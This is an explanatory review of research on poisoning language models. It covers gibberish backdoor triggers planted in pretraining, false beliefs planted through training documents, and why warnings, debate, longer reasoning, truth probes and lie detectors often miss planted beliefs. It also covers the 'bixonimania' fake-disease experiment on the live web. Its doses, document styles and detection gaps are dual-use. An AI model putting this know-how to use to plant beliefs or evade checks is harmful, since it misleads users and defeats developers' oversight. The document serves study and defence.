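$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

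The researchers counted the backdoor as working if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were as hard to predict, on average, as a random pick from 50 equally likely tokens.

With 250 documents, the trigger raised it by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the backdoor didn't work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the backdoor had required a fixed share of the training text, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

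A second backdoor made Pythia, a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights, switch from English to German. How often it worked also depended on the number of planted examples the model had seen. When the researchers then continued training on clean text only, the success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%. The speed of the decline varied with how they had mixed in the planted examples, but they compared only three mixtures and did not draw a general rule.

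In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 4 billion weights to test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues hadn't tested this. The backdoor survived all the later training and was stronger in larger models, but 2,500 planted documents produced only a faint version of it, in a single run. The figure of 250 documents from Souly and colleagues therefore applies only to one very simple behaviour.

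Printing random characters after an odd phrase is also different from holding a false belief. A model that does this will still answer a question about migraine as it did before, and the reader who asks has no reason to type the phrase, so the seller of the herbal extract would gain nothing.

### False answers without a trigger

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had already planted both beliefs and backdoors in models. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. To plant beliefs, they wrote 100 comparisons, half about products, such as HP and Epson printers, and half about facts, where the planted text always favoured the wrong answer. After fine-tuning the models on clean data, they tested the comparisons in new wordings and checked whether the planted answer was more probable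 than its opposite.

The bias remained after fine-tuning. One of the largest models generated false claims that Texas is not bigger than California and that Texas covers 121,500 square miles, less than half its real area.

This took a lot of text. 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, or about a million for each comparison if the researchers divided them evenly. Each comparison's share would then be more than twice the combined length of all 250 gibberish documents. Zhang and colleagues also report an attack that worked at 0.001%, but it was another gibberish backdoor. They tested beliefs only at 0.1%.

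Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, varied how much true text contradicted each planted claim, which the previous experiment did not do. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and continued training them only on text about 52 facts, written in the style of encyclopedias, news reports, forums and so on. In each run, a fixed share of the passages gave the same wrong answer, for example that the tiger is the fastest animal.

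| Share of passages with the false answer | Share of the models' answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | more than 55%, up to about 64% |

According to the paper's abstract, 50–100% false text flipped over 55% of responses, but the detailed results support this only when at least 90% of the text was false. Typically, another 25–35% of answers matched neither the true nor the false version. Among the remaining answers, the false share rose roughly in line with the share of false passages, from very roughly a tenth to two-fifths to more than four-fifths.

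The false answer also spread beyond the language of the training text, though less reliably. When Churina and colleagues asked the same questions in Russian, the models gave fewer correct answers than before, but more of their errors were unclear answers and fewer were the planted false answer.

Researchers invented most of these falsehoods for their experiments. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used one that had circulated outside the laboratory. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people in New South Wales for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over the fires, but had charged 24 of them with lighting fires deliberately.

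Tian and Rizoiu gave a recent Qwen model a short round of further training in which 100 passages from the misleading posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They ran this three times and asked each model for twelve summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. The models stated the arson arrests as fact in 15 of 36 answers, ranging from 2 of 12 in one run to 8 of 12 in another. Models trained on corrected versions of the posts did so in 3 of 36 answers, and models trained on neutral text in 1 of 36. The models trained on the misleading posts made the claim this often even though ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson and the original training had presumably included accurate reports of the fires.

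### What the planted text competes with

A short calculation suggests why a trigger needs so much less text than a belief. Suppose that a question has one true and one false answer, and that the corpus gives the true answer $n_t$ times and the false one $n_f$ times. If the model gives the false answer probability $p$ and the true one $1-p$, the part of the training loss that depends on $p$ is

$$-n_f \log p - n_t \log(1-p)$$

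Setting the derivative to zero shows that this is smallest when

$$p = \frac{n_f}{n_f + n_t}$$

A model that fits its corpus well will therefore give each answer about as often as the corpus does. Text about other subjects isn't part of the fraction. If a trigger occurs nowhere else, $n_t = 0$ and $p = 1$, whether the rest of the corpus has 12 billion tokens or 260 billion. For the company that wrote 200 of the 205 pages about the herbal extract, $p$ would be 98%, even if the other five pages all contradicted it. If 200 pages named Marseille as the capital of France and 200,000 named Paris, $p$ would be 0.1%.

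If this is right, the share that matters is the planted share of the text about one fact, which would be tiny for well-known facts and could be close to 100% in a data void. This is an inference, and the formula leaves out a lot, including what a model learns from related subjects. It also assumes that the model has seen a statement often enough to learn it, and 100 documents were too few even for gibberish. A direct test would vary the amount of true text about a single fact across full pretraining runs, which none of the experiments here did.

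Souly and colleagues offer another explanation for their result. They suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text. This may be partly right, but their models of 600 million and 2 billion weights were about as easy to poison when trained on twice the usual amount of text as on half the usual amount. The lack of competing text can explain this, but model size can't.

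Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested competition directly, with mathematics problems instead of facts. Each problem appeared in the corpus once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, models of four sizes gave the correct solution between 46.7% and 49.3% of the probability, after an adjustment for length. This is very close to the 50% that the formula predicts. (One other false rule, which spoiled only the first multiplication, did somewhat worse than the truth, for reasons Krestnikov couldn't explain.)

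Random mistakes were less successful, mostly because they differed from each other. If ten different wrong answers share half the probability, each gets 5%, and the correct answer is the most likely at 50% even though the model doesn't favor true answers. In the largest model of this set, with 86 million weights, the correct answer got slightly more than that, at 59% of the total. Honest errors on the web also often differ from each other, while a campaign repeats one claim.

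In *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, Peng, Wu and Chen (2025) tested how false text affects a model's accuracy on real facts. They chose ten pairs of topics, each with one well-known topic and one obscure one, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. They changed one detail in texts about each topic, such as the year a company was founded, and fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the altered texts. After 200 altered samples, the error rate on that detail had risen by 34.9 percentage points for the well-known topics and 53.6 points for the obscure ones.

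The gap remained when Peng and colleagues added 49 or 99 passages of general text for every altered one. Such text doesn't contradict the altered detail, so the formula doesn't predict that it would protect the detail. They suspect that frequent repetition stores a well-known fact in many parts of the weights, so that some copies survive. This fits an older survey, *Language Model Behavior* (2023), which reports that models answer a question better when more training documents relate to it, and worse when researchers remove those documents.

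Experiments on undoing a planted belief support the same conclusion. Tian and Rizoiu taught Qwen models false capital cities, then trained them further on text that didn't mention the countries concerned. The models began their answers with the false city on 121 of 165 prompts before this extra training and on 146 afterwards. When the extra training contained true statements about the same capitals, the models preferred the true city in 98.8% of comparisons. (Their decisions weren't always correct even when their answers were, as the next section discusses.) Training on unrelated text did, however, weaken the language-switching backdoor planted in Pythia.

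Some false claims are about events that never happened, so no true claim competes with them. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied attackers who plant claims through the feedback that users give on a chatbot's answers. One invented headline was that the S&P 500 share index had dropped 9%. The attack used no trigger, but as with backdoors, its success depended mainly on the number of planted samples, and 100 of them mixed with 10,000 clean ones still worked 73% of the time. The attack most likely worked because nobody writes articles denying a crash that nobody has reported, though the experiment didn't test this.

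### Evidence against the inference

Churina and colleagues found that models shifted further towards the false answer on common, concrete facts than on specialised ones, the opposite of what the formula seems to predict. Tian and Rizoiu also found famous facts easy to override. After training on 1,000 false statements about each capital, including that Berlin is the capital of France, their eight models preferred the false city in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons.

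In both experiments, the false text was added after pretraining, in a round of training where little or nothing contradicted it. Pretraining had included many thousands of statements that Paris is the capital of France, but the new round didn't repeat them. Recent text seems to affect a model much more than older text, so the fraction may have to be calculated separately for each stage of training. A model's confidence in a common fact may also fall further simply because it starts higher.

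When developers keep a model current by training it on new web pages, a fact supported by thousands of old documents could become vulnerable if a campaign supplies most of the new ones. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that updating a model's knowledge damaged popular facts more often than rare ones, even when the update concerned something else, and that changes to popular facts spread further to related facts.

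Documents within a single training stage also differ in how much they influence a model. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that contradicted each other. The models learned faster from formal texts with few spelling mistakes, and favoured what those texts said. Larger models showed a stronger preference. The preference seems to arise because models favour texts that resemble those agreeing with the majority, and the researchers could create new preferences by changing which kind of text did so. This benefits medical journals, but also a sham institute that publishes well-edited pages. If a quality filter also repeats the best-written pages, as Olmo 3's does, the institute's pages could gain further influence.

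### Why ordinary tests miss planted beliefs

Developers would probably not notice a planted belief from their usual benchmark scores, because few planted claims match any test question. On MMLU, a widely used set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, Peng and colleagues' model scored 68.3 before training on 200 altered samples and 67.6 after.

Even when a model's benchmark score drops after training on false text, the falsehoods may not be the cause. When Tian and Rizoiu taught false capitals to a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, its MMLU score fell by 4.39 points. But an otherwise identical model that learned the true capitals lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point difference was small enough to be chance. Without the second model, they would have blamed the falsehoods for a drop that any further training of this kind would have caused.

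In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers directly edited 1.1% of a medical model's weights, without planting any text, to make it repeat false biomedical claims. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 such claims. The model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks, so its scores on those tasks did not reveal the change.

Reading what a model writes is slower than scoring multiple-choice answers, but it can catch more. Tian and Rizoiu note that Daniel Alber and colleagues used blinded clinical review to judge the harm in passages generated by poisoned medical models in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper. But reviewers can only recognise errors in the passages they read, so somebody still has to ask the model about the right subject.

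General test scores do fall when bad text makes up a large share of the whole corpus. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that models became worse at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their corpus grew, following an approximate power law. A campaign about one herbal extract is far too small to have a detectable effect on such a measure.

### From laboratory models to commercial ones

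The experiments give conflicting results on whether size protects a model. In Peng and colleagues' tests, smaller models were affected more than larger ones. Hu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable, and Souly and colleagues found little difference. *PoisonForge* (2026), which planted biases during fine-tuning in models of 2 to 32 billion weights, found no consistent relationship. These studies planted different things at different stages of training, so each result may be correct for the case it tested. None of them is a safe basis for predicting the effect on a much larger model.

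The gap in the amount of training text is as big as the gap in model size. Souly and colleagues' largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 on more than 5 trillion. Their 250 documents would make up less than 0.00001% of a corpus that size. The result would have to hold over another twentyfold increase in clean text, beyond the twentyfold range they tested. It may well hold if nothing else in the corpus contains the trigger. But the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 was also trained on more than 150 tokens per weight, compared with about 20 in most of these experiments, and longer clean training could weaken a backdoor.

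Most of the planted text was also unlike anything a real campaign would publish. Filters can easily catch random tokens, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so the attack that needed the fewest documents is also one of the easiest to block. They wrote their planted beliefs as chats between a user and an assistant. A company selling an extract would publish articles and patient stories, which pass filters more easily but may teach a model less directly. The bushfire posts are the closest to real propaganda, but that test covered only one family of claims in a brief round of extra training.

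Outsiders can't close these gaps without the leading companies' corpora and training details. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the companies could add harmless backdoors to their own large training runs, at several doses, and check which ones remain at the end. The companies could do the same with harmless false facts about both famous and obscure subjects.

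## Experiments on whether questioning reveals a planted belief

A reader who doubts a chatbot's claim about the herbal extract will probably ask if it is sure. A developer can also warn the model that its training data contained falsehoods, have it criticise its own answer, or give it more time to reason. But any new answer comes from the same weights as the first, so these methods can expose a planted belief only if something else in the weights conflicts with it.

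### Forty thousand documents about one falsehood

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a separate copy of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on each of 24 false facts. The training data for each copy consisted of 40,000 synthetic documents about its false fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Another model wrote the synthetic documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, from a description of a world in which the fact was true, including causes and consequences.

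| Grade of falsehood | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Events before the model's knowledge ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Events after the model's knowledge ends | 5 | The American tariffs announced in April 2025 never took effect |

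Slocum and colleagues tested whether the models used the false facts in related tasks, maintained them when challenged, and represented them internally like true ones. In the related tasks, a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimate bakeries' maintenance budgets. The models generally applied the false facts rather than only repeating them, though less reliably when the falsehood was blatant.

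The documents for one false fact came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Models usually adopted the false answers after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, far more than the 200 pages about the herbal extract. For the more plausible facts, repeating a smaller set of documents many times also worked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how easily a company could plant a belief, but better evidence of what happens when somebody questions a model that already has one.

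### Warnings, criticism and debate

The researchers first warned each model that it had just learned something false, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. This barely changed the trained models' answers, but an unaltered Llama that had received the falsehood only in its instructions often returned to the truth. The warning can expose a false claim that a model repeats only because of its instructions, but it does little once training has changed the model's default answers.

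The trained model said that Kansas voters had passed the abortion amendment by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% had rejected it. It gave the same answer after the warning. The researchers then told it that the answer came from a different model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with the answer. The trained model made a muddled point about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

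Criticism mainly exposed blatant falsehoods. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Its weights presumably still held a lot of information about physics that conflicts with the false law, but much less about one state's referendum. In some cases, criticism worked better when the researchers attributed the text to another model, so a developer who relies on self-critique should probably do the same.

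In the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns pointing out contradictions in a trained model's account. Most of the plausible falsehoods survived, and the trained models often argued back with details from their documents. In the Kansas debate, Claude objected that such a narrow win could hardly have changed the law so quickly. The trained model replied that rural turnout had been unexpectedly high and that supporters had planned their legal strategy in advance. An argument like Claude's works only if the false account is inconsistent, and the researchers had made theirs consistent, as a company that sells an extract can also do.

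A third model judged whether each answer matched the true or the false version, and the researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the results.

Outside evidence had a much stronger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned a detailed true account, many trained models dropped the planted belief. But a false account returned the same way swayed the unaltered Llama about as strongly, even though it had started with the correct belief. Whether a search helps or harms the reader with the migraine question therefore depends on whether it finds a trial registry or the company's pages.

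### Longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues also planted six of the false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering. They lengthened its reasoning in four ways, for example by asking for up to 30 steps or setting an exact number of tokens, and told it to look for contradictions with its other knowledge. None of these changes consistently reduced the false answers.

The model switched between the true and the false claim while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched to the truth when the falsehood was blatant and to the falsehood when it was more plausible. In one passage about cakes, it wrote that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

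The test stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model only repeated itself after that. A model trained to question its own knowledge might do better, but it would still need something to check the claim against. It might have learned about the herbal extract almost entirely from the company's pages, in which case more reasoning would give it no independent evidence.

### Recognising a fake document and learning from it anyway

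Before training Llama on the false documents, Slocum and colleagues asked it to rate how synthetic a sample of them looked. For most facts, it rated them as highly synthetic, but it still learned the false facts from them. After training, each model rated the documents about its own planted fact as more realistic than the original Llama had. For the Kansas vote and a false story about a drug approval, the trained models even rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages.

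In another test, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document stating that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version listed the false parts. Both notices weakened the model's belief in the blatant falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. A retraction notice above an otherwise unchanged article may therefore do little to stop a model from learning the article's claims, though nobody tested this with real retractions.

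A developer who wants to use a model to find bad documents in a corpus should therefore do so, and delete them, before training on the corpus. Asking the trained model later which of its sources were reliable would be a poor substitute.

An examiner can also ask a model what false information it has learned. Some models named the planted subject, but they did so about as often when the researchers asked for recently learned true information. So they were naming a subject that was prominent in their training, without recognising it as false. The effect almost disappeared when the researchers mixed in ordinary web text and slightly changed the training method. An examining model that asked questions over four turns had more success.

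Asking about "surprising beliefs" also worked well, because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. A careful campaigner could avoid such words. A few hundred planted pages would also be much less prominent in a full-sized corpus than they were in this experiment.

### From an answer to a decision

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether a model's response to a direct question about a fact predicts how the model uses that fact. They used the eight models from the previous section that had learned false capitals, such as Berlin for France. A control copy of each model had seen true statements in the same positions. For the direct question, they compared the probabilities each model gave the true and planted capitals.

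They then used each model's answers in a guessing game. A simple program has eight cards with a city on each, and must choose the capital of France. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each of which names four of the cities. This example board follows the rules of the game:

| Is the capital of France one of these? | If it is Paris | If it is Berlin | If it is Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Madrid, Paris, Berlin, Lima | yes | yes | yes |
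| 2. Oslo, Paris, Cairo, Lima | yes | no | no |
| 3. Madrid, Oslo, Berlin, Cairo | no | yes | yes |
| 4. Tokyo, Berlin, Cairo, Lima | no | yes | no |
| 5. Madrid, Paris, Tokyo, Cairo | yes | no | yes |
| 6. Oslo, Paris, Tokyo, Berlin | yes | yes | no |
| 7. Madrid, Oslo, Tokyo, Lima | no | no | yes |

The program picks the city whose column best matches the model's answers. Paris and Berlin differ only on questions 2 to 5. Paris still wins if the model gives the Berlin answer to one of those questions, but Berlin wins if the model gives it to three. If the model gives the Berlin answers to questions 2 and 3 and the Paris answers to the rest, Paris, Berlin and Madrid each match five answers. The program then breaks the tie using the model's confidence in its answers, so it may pick Madrid even though no training text gave Madrid as the capital of France.

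The results below are percentages, averaged over five training runs per model.

| Model | Planted city, asked directly | Planted card in game: control | Planted card in game: false training | True card in game: control | True card in game: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100.0 | 6.9 | 21.3 | 56.5 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100.0 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
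| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 91.4 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 84.7 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 95.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 88.1 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 99.4 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 95.8 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 84.2 | 78.9 |

The models nearly always chose the planted city when asked directly, but in the game the program picked it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. An examiner who relied on the direct question would greatly overestimate how often the falsehood determined the decision.

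But counting only the planted choices would underestimate the damage. Gemma's false training raised them by 10.3 points but lowered correct choices by 26.4, so most of the new errors were choices of other cities. Someone who saw only those errors would have no reason to suspect a planted belief.

### Facts that pass the direct question

Tian and Rizoiu also trained the two smallest models on half as many false statements. Each model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs), so an examiner would have found nothing wrong in those cases. But the same cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which false training changed the smaller model's choice from the correct one to the planted one, and for 12 of 18 in the larger model. Differences between two truthfully trained copies would explain only about 3 such changes in the smaller model and 1.5 in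 the larger.

A pass-or-fail score does not show how close the result was. For the facts that passed, the smaller model originally gave the true capital roughly 100 million times the probability of the planted one, averaged per token. After the false training, the ratio was about 1.2.

The form of the question can also determine whether the falsehood appears. The researchers asked one model with 1.5 billion weights for the currency used in Chile's capital, and it correctly answered the Chilean peso. When they told it to name the capital first, it answered Berlin and the euro. Only four questions passed all their checks for a fair comparison, so the experiment shows that the effect can happen but not how common it is. Still, asking a model to reason step by step may bring a planted belief into an answer that would otherwise have been right.

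A question can be about the exact subject of a planted error and still not reveal it. Tian and Rizoiu taught a model to place the spleen on the wrong side of the body. The model failed all 12 of their own questions about the spleen's position, but correctly answered both questions about its location in MMLU, a general knowledge test.

Correcting a model's direct answers doesn't always correct its decisions that rely on the same fact. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on false statements about capitals in place of the true ones, then trained it on the truth. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but the program found the capital on only 10.8% of boards, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Control copies that received the same correction scored 88.4%.

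The program rarely picked the planted city, so the planted belief had not simply survived the correction. The game score had been above 80% before the correction, so the correction itself seems to have disrupted the model's answers. This happened in all three runs, but with one small model. When the false statements had instead appeared alongside true ones, the score after correction was 82.7%. Results from other model families were unclear because their control copies also lost the ability to play.

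### A story that outlived its number

Tian and Rizoiu's more realistic case used the bushfire posts. Of the 15 answers that repeated the posts' claim of mass arson arrests, only seven gave the figure 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. An examiner who searched for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To test the effects of the number and the wording separately, the researchers wrote new passages that combined either 24 or 183 people with either "arson arrests" or charges over allegedly deliberate fires. With the arrest wording, models claimed arson arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and in 66.7% when it was 183. With the charges wording, they never claimed arson arrests. Checking only the number would therefore miss a model that gave the right number but falsely claimed arson arrests.

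Models trained on the original posts also kept overestimating the number of people police had charged with lighting fires deliberately, even after they had mostly stopped repeating the false figure of 183. The researchers asked the models for the number, then applied a rule that checked whether each answer was above 50 and whether it was above 100. The true figure is 24, so both checks should have come out negative. Between an early and a late point in training, replies of 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96 because many of the replies had changed to 133. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions, so the posts can't explain all of these errors. Models trained on corrected posts made 48.

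### Why planted facts spread in one experiment and not the other

Slocum and colleagues' models used planted facts widely, while Tian and Rizoiu's mostly failed to act on them. The training text probably explains much of the difference. Tian and Rizoiu repeated short statements about capitals in a few fixed forms. Slocum and colleagues used varied documents that spelled out causes and consequences. When they used fewer kinds of document but kept the total number the same, the models' answers to direct questions hardly changed, but the models applied the false fact much less in related tasks. A direct question would therefore not distinguish a shallow planted belief from one that affects a model's other work.

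The pages about the herbal extract also vary in kind, so they are closer to the varied documents. The company's claim resembles the plausible falsehoods that survived criticism. If the company claimed that the extract let people live without food, self-critique would probably help, because a model has learned a great deal from other authors that contradicts this.

Slocum and colleagues also scored answers differently, discarding ambiguous ones and sorting the rest by which of two accounts they fitted, whereas Tian and Rizoiu included wrong choices that fitted neither account. These choices made up much of the damage Tian and Rizoiu found. They could attribute that damage to the false text only because they had control models, which an outsider examining a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

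### Reading the model's internal state

Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes while processing a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the planted facts. Except for the most blatant planted facts, the probe mostly classified the planted version as true and the real version as false.

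The probe gave much the same result for the unaltered model that had only received the falsehood in its instructions, although a warning often made that model drop the claim. A reading of "true" is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) makes the related point that truth probes may be measuring how coherent or likely a statement is.

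A probe designed to find planted facts did better. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama. They trained the probe on these and 20 unplanted facts, leaving out one subject at a time to test it on. The probe caught most of the planted falsehoods in the left-out subjects, but it missed all of those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. An examiner would need a set of known planted facts to train such a probe, and the probe may partly detect the style of synthetic documents instead of falsehood.

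Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared inside the model. The words appeared when a copy processed other false facts but not when it processed the one it was trained on, so the lens failed to flag the fact an examiner would want to find.

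Lie detectors can also miss planted beliefs, because they look for a conflict between a model's answer and what it otherwise treats as true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a lie as an answer that contradicts the model's default answer, and leaves out questions whose default answer is wrong. A successful planted belief produces a wrong default answer of this kind.

Probes are more useful when a model contains the right answer but doesn't give it. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 50% on a balanced test because it answered yes to all 1,200 questions. A probe of its internal state scored 89.8%. A probe might therefore catch a model that is going along with a false claim in its instructions. It would be less reliable outside the task it was trained on, since *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found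 that probes for different tasks rely on almost unrelated features.

A developer who has kept a copy of the model from before a suspect round of training can compare it with the later model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) did this for several of the same facts, including the false baking tips and the Kansas vote. The differences in activations revealed the planted subject even when both models were reading unrelated text. Using fewer planted documents or mixing in ordinary text weakened these traces, though it could also weaken the belief. If the company's pages entered during pretraining, they were mixed with billions of others from the start, so the developer has no earlier copy of the model that differs only in lacking them.

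## Falsehoods planted on the live web

Outsiders can't retrain ChatGPT or look inside its weights, but they can publish a falsehood on the web and see whether the chatbot repeats it. The best-known test of this kind used bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented with her team in 2024. The journalist Chris Stokel-Walker reported on the experiment in *Nature* in April 2026.

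In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that few of her students, most of them in medicine, understood where language models get their information. She wanted an example they could follow from the first mention of a disease to a chatbot's diagnosis. In the disease she invented, blue light from screens makes the eyes sore and turns the eyelids pink. She chose a name containing the psychiatric term "mania" because no doctor should believe it.

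### From two blog posts to a medical journal

The team put out two blog posts and two preprints, research papers posted online without peer review.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March 2024 | Blog posts about bixonimania appear on Medium, a public blogging site |
| 13 April 2024 | Microsoft's Copilot describes it as a real condition |
| 26 April 2024 | The team posts the first preprint |
| 6 May 2024 | The team posts the second preprint |
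| 27 November 2024 | The medical journal *Cureus* publishes a paper that cites the disease |
| March 2026 | ChatGPT gives contradictory answers about it |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts the paper |
| 7 April 2026 | *Nature* reports the experiment |
| 10 April 2026 | The preprint server withdraws the second preprint |

The preprints were full of warnings. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, means roughly "the lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. At least one of the two included a statement that the entire paper was made up. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), reports a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*, for "its work in advanced trickery". It also sorts patients into skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from I to VI. But its abstract reads much like any other, with significance levels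 and a call for further research, and doesn't mention that the patients are invented. A person or program that read only the abstract would have missed the plainest warnings.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes chatbot answers from April 2024. Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. La Nación (2026) reports that Perplexity said one person in 90,000 might have it.

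Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, and others were to descriptions of symptoms. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. The full headline of *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, an article for nurses, says ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but the article gives no evidence for that number.

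### What the dates rule out

Da Costa, in *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, dates Copilot's answer to 13 April, 13 days before the first preprint, so it can't have come from either preprint. Some retellings have the order wrong. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, writes that chatbots began describing the disease within weeks of the fake studies, which may be true of later answers but not of Copilot's.

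That leaves the blog posts, which were then about four weeks old. Copilot was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine, and a search for a word that existed nowhere else would have found them easily. Four weeks is very little time for text to reach a released model's weights through training, so Copilot is much more likely to have retrieved the posts than to have been trained on them. The same goes for Gemini's answer from that month. The experiment's earliest results are therefore better evidence about search than about training data, although Osmanovic Thunström presents it as a lesson about training data and starts her account with Common Crawl.

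A third possibility is that a chatbot had read nothing about the disease and just accepted the question's premise. Copilot's sentence contains no fact that it would have needed to look up. Blue light is a more specific detail, although the person asking may have mentioned it first. The most convincing evidence of copying comes from answers in which a chatbot gave the name after hearing only symptoms, because it could hardly have invented the same word by chance. To distinguish copying from accepting the premise, the team could have asked about a second imaginary disease that nobody had written about.

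The dates can't be used to tell whether the chatbots' answers from 2026 came from training or from search. In March of that year, ChatGPT described bixonimania to *Nature* as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it described the disease as real. Copilot described it as not yet a widely recognised diagnosis, and Perplexity as an emerging term. By then the developers had had nearly two years to train on the posts, the preprints and the journal article, and a search could still find some of them. Asking the same model with its search tool switched off would help to separate the two.

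OpenAI told *Nature* that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information. A Google spokesperson said that the company had always been open about the limits of generative AI, and that Gemini advises people to consult professionals about medical matters. Gemini had told users to see an ophthalmologist, which is sensible advice for anyone with sore eyes, but it had also given them a false diagnosis of bixonimania.

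### A citation from a real journal

The *Cureus* paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), reports on 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in India. Patients with mild dark circles spent an average of 3.1 hours a day at a screen, and those with severe ones spent 6.6 hours. The paper then describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites a source for it. The false claim fitted the screen-time result well, which may be why neither the researchers nor the reviewers questioned it.

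This was citogenesis with a preprint server in place of Wikipedia. A reader who looked up bixonimania in 2025 could have found blog posts, two preprints and a peer-reviewed article, all of which traced back to one source in Gothenburg. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the peer-reviewed article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have asked the same model the same questions before and after the article came out.

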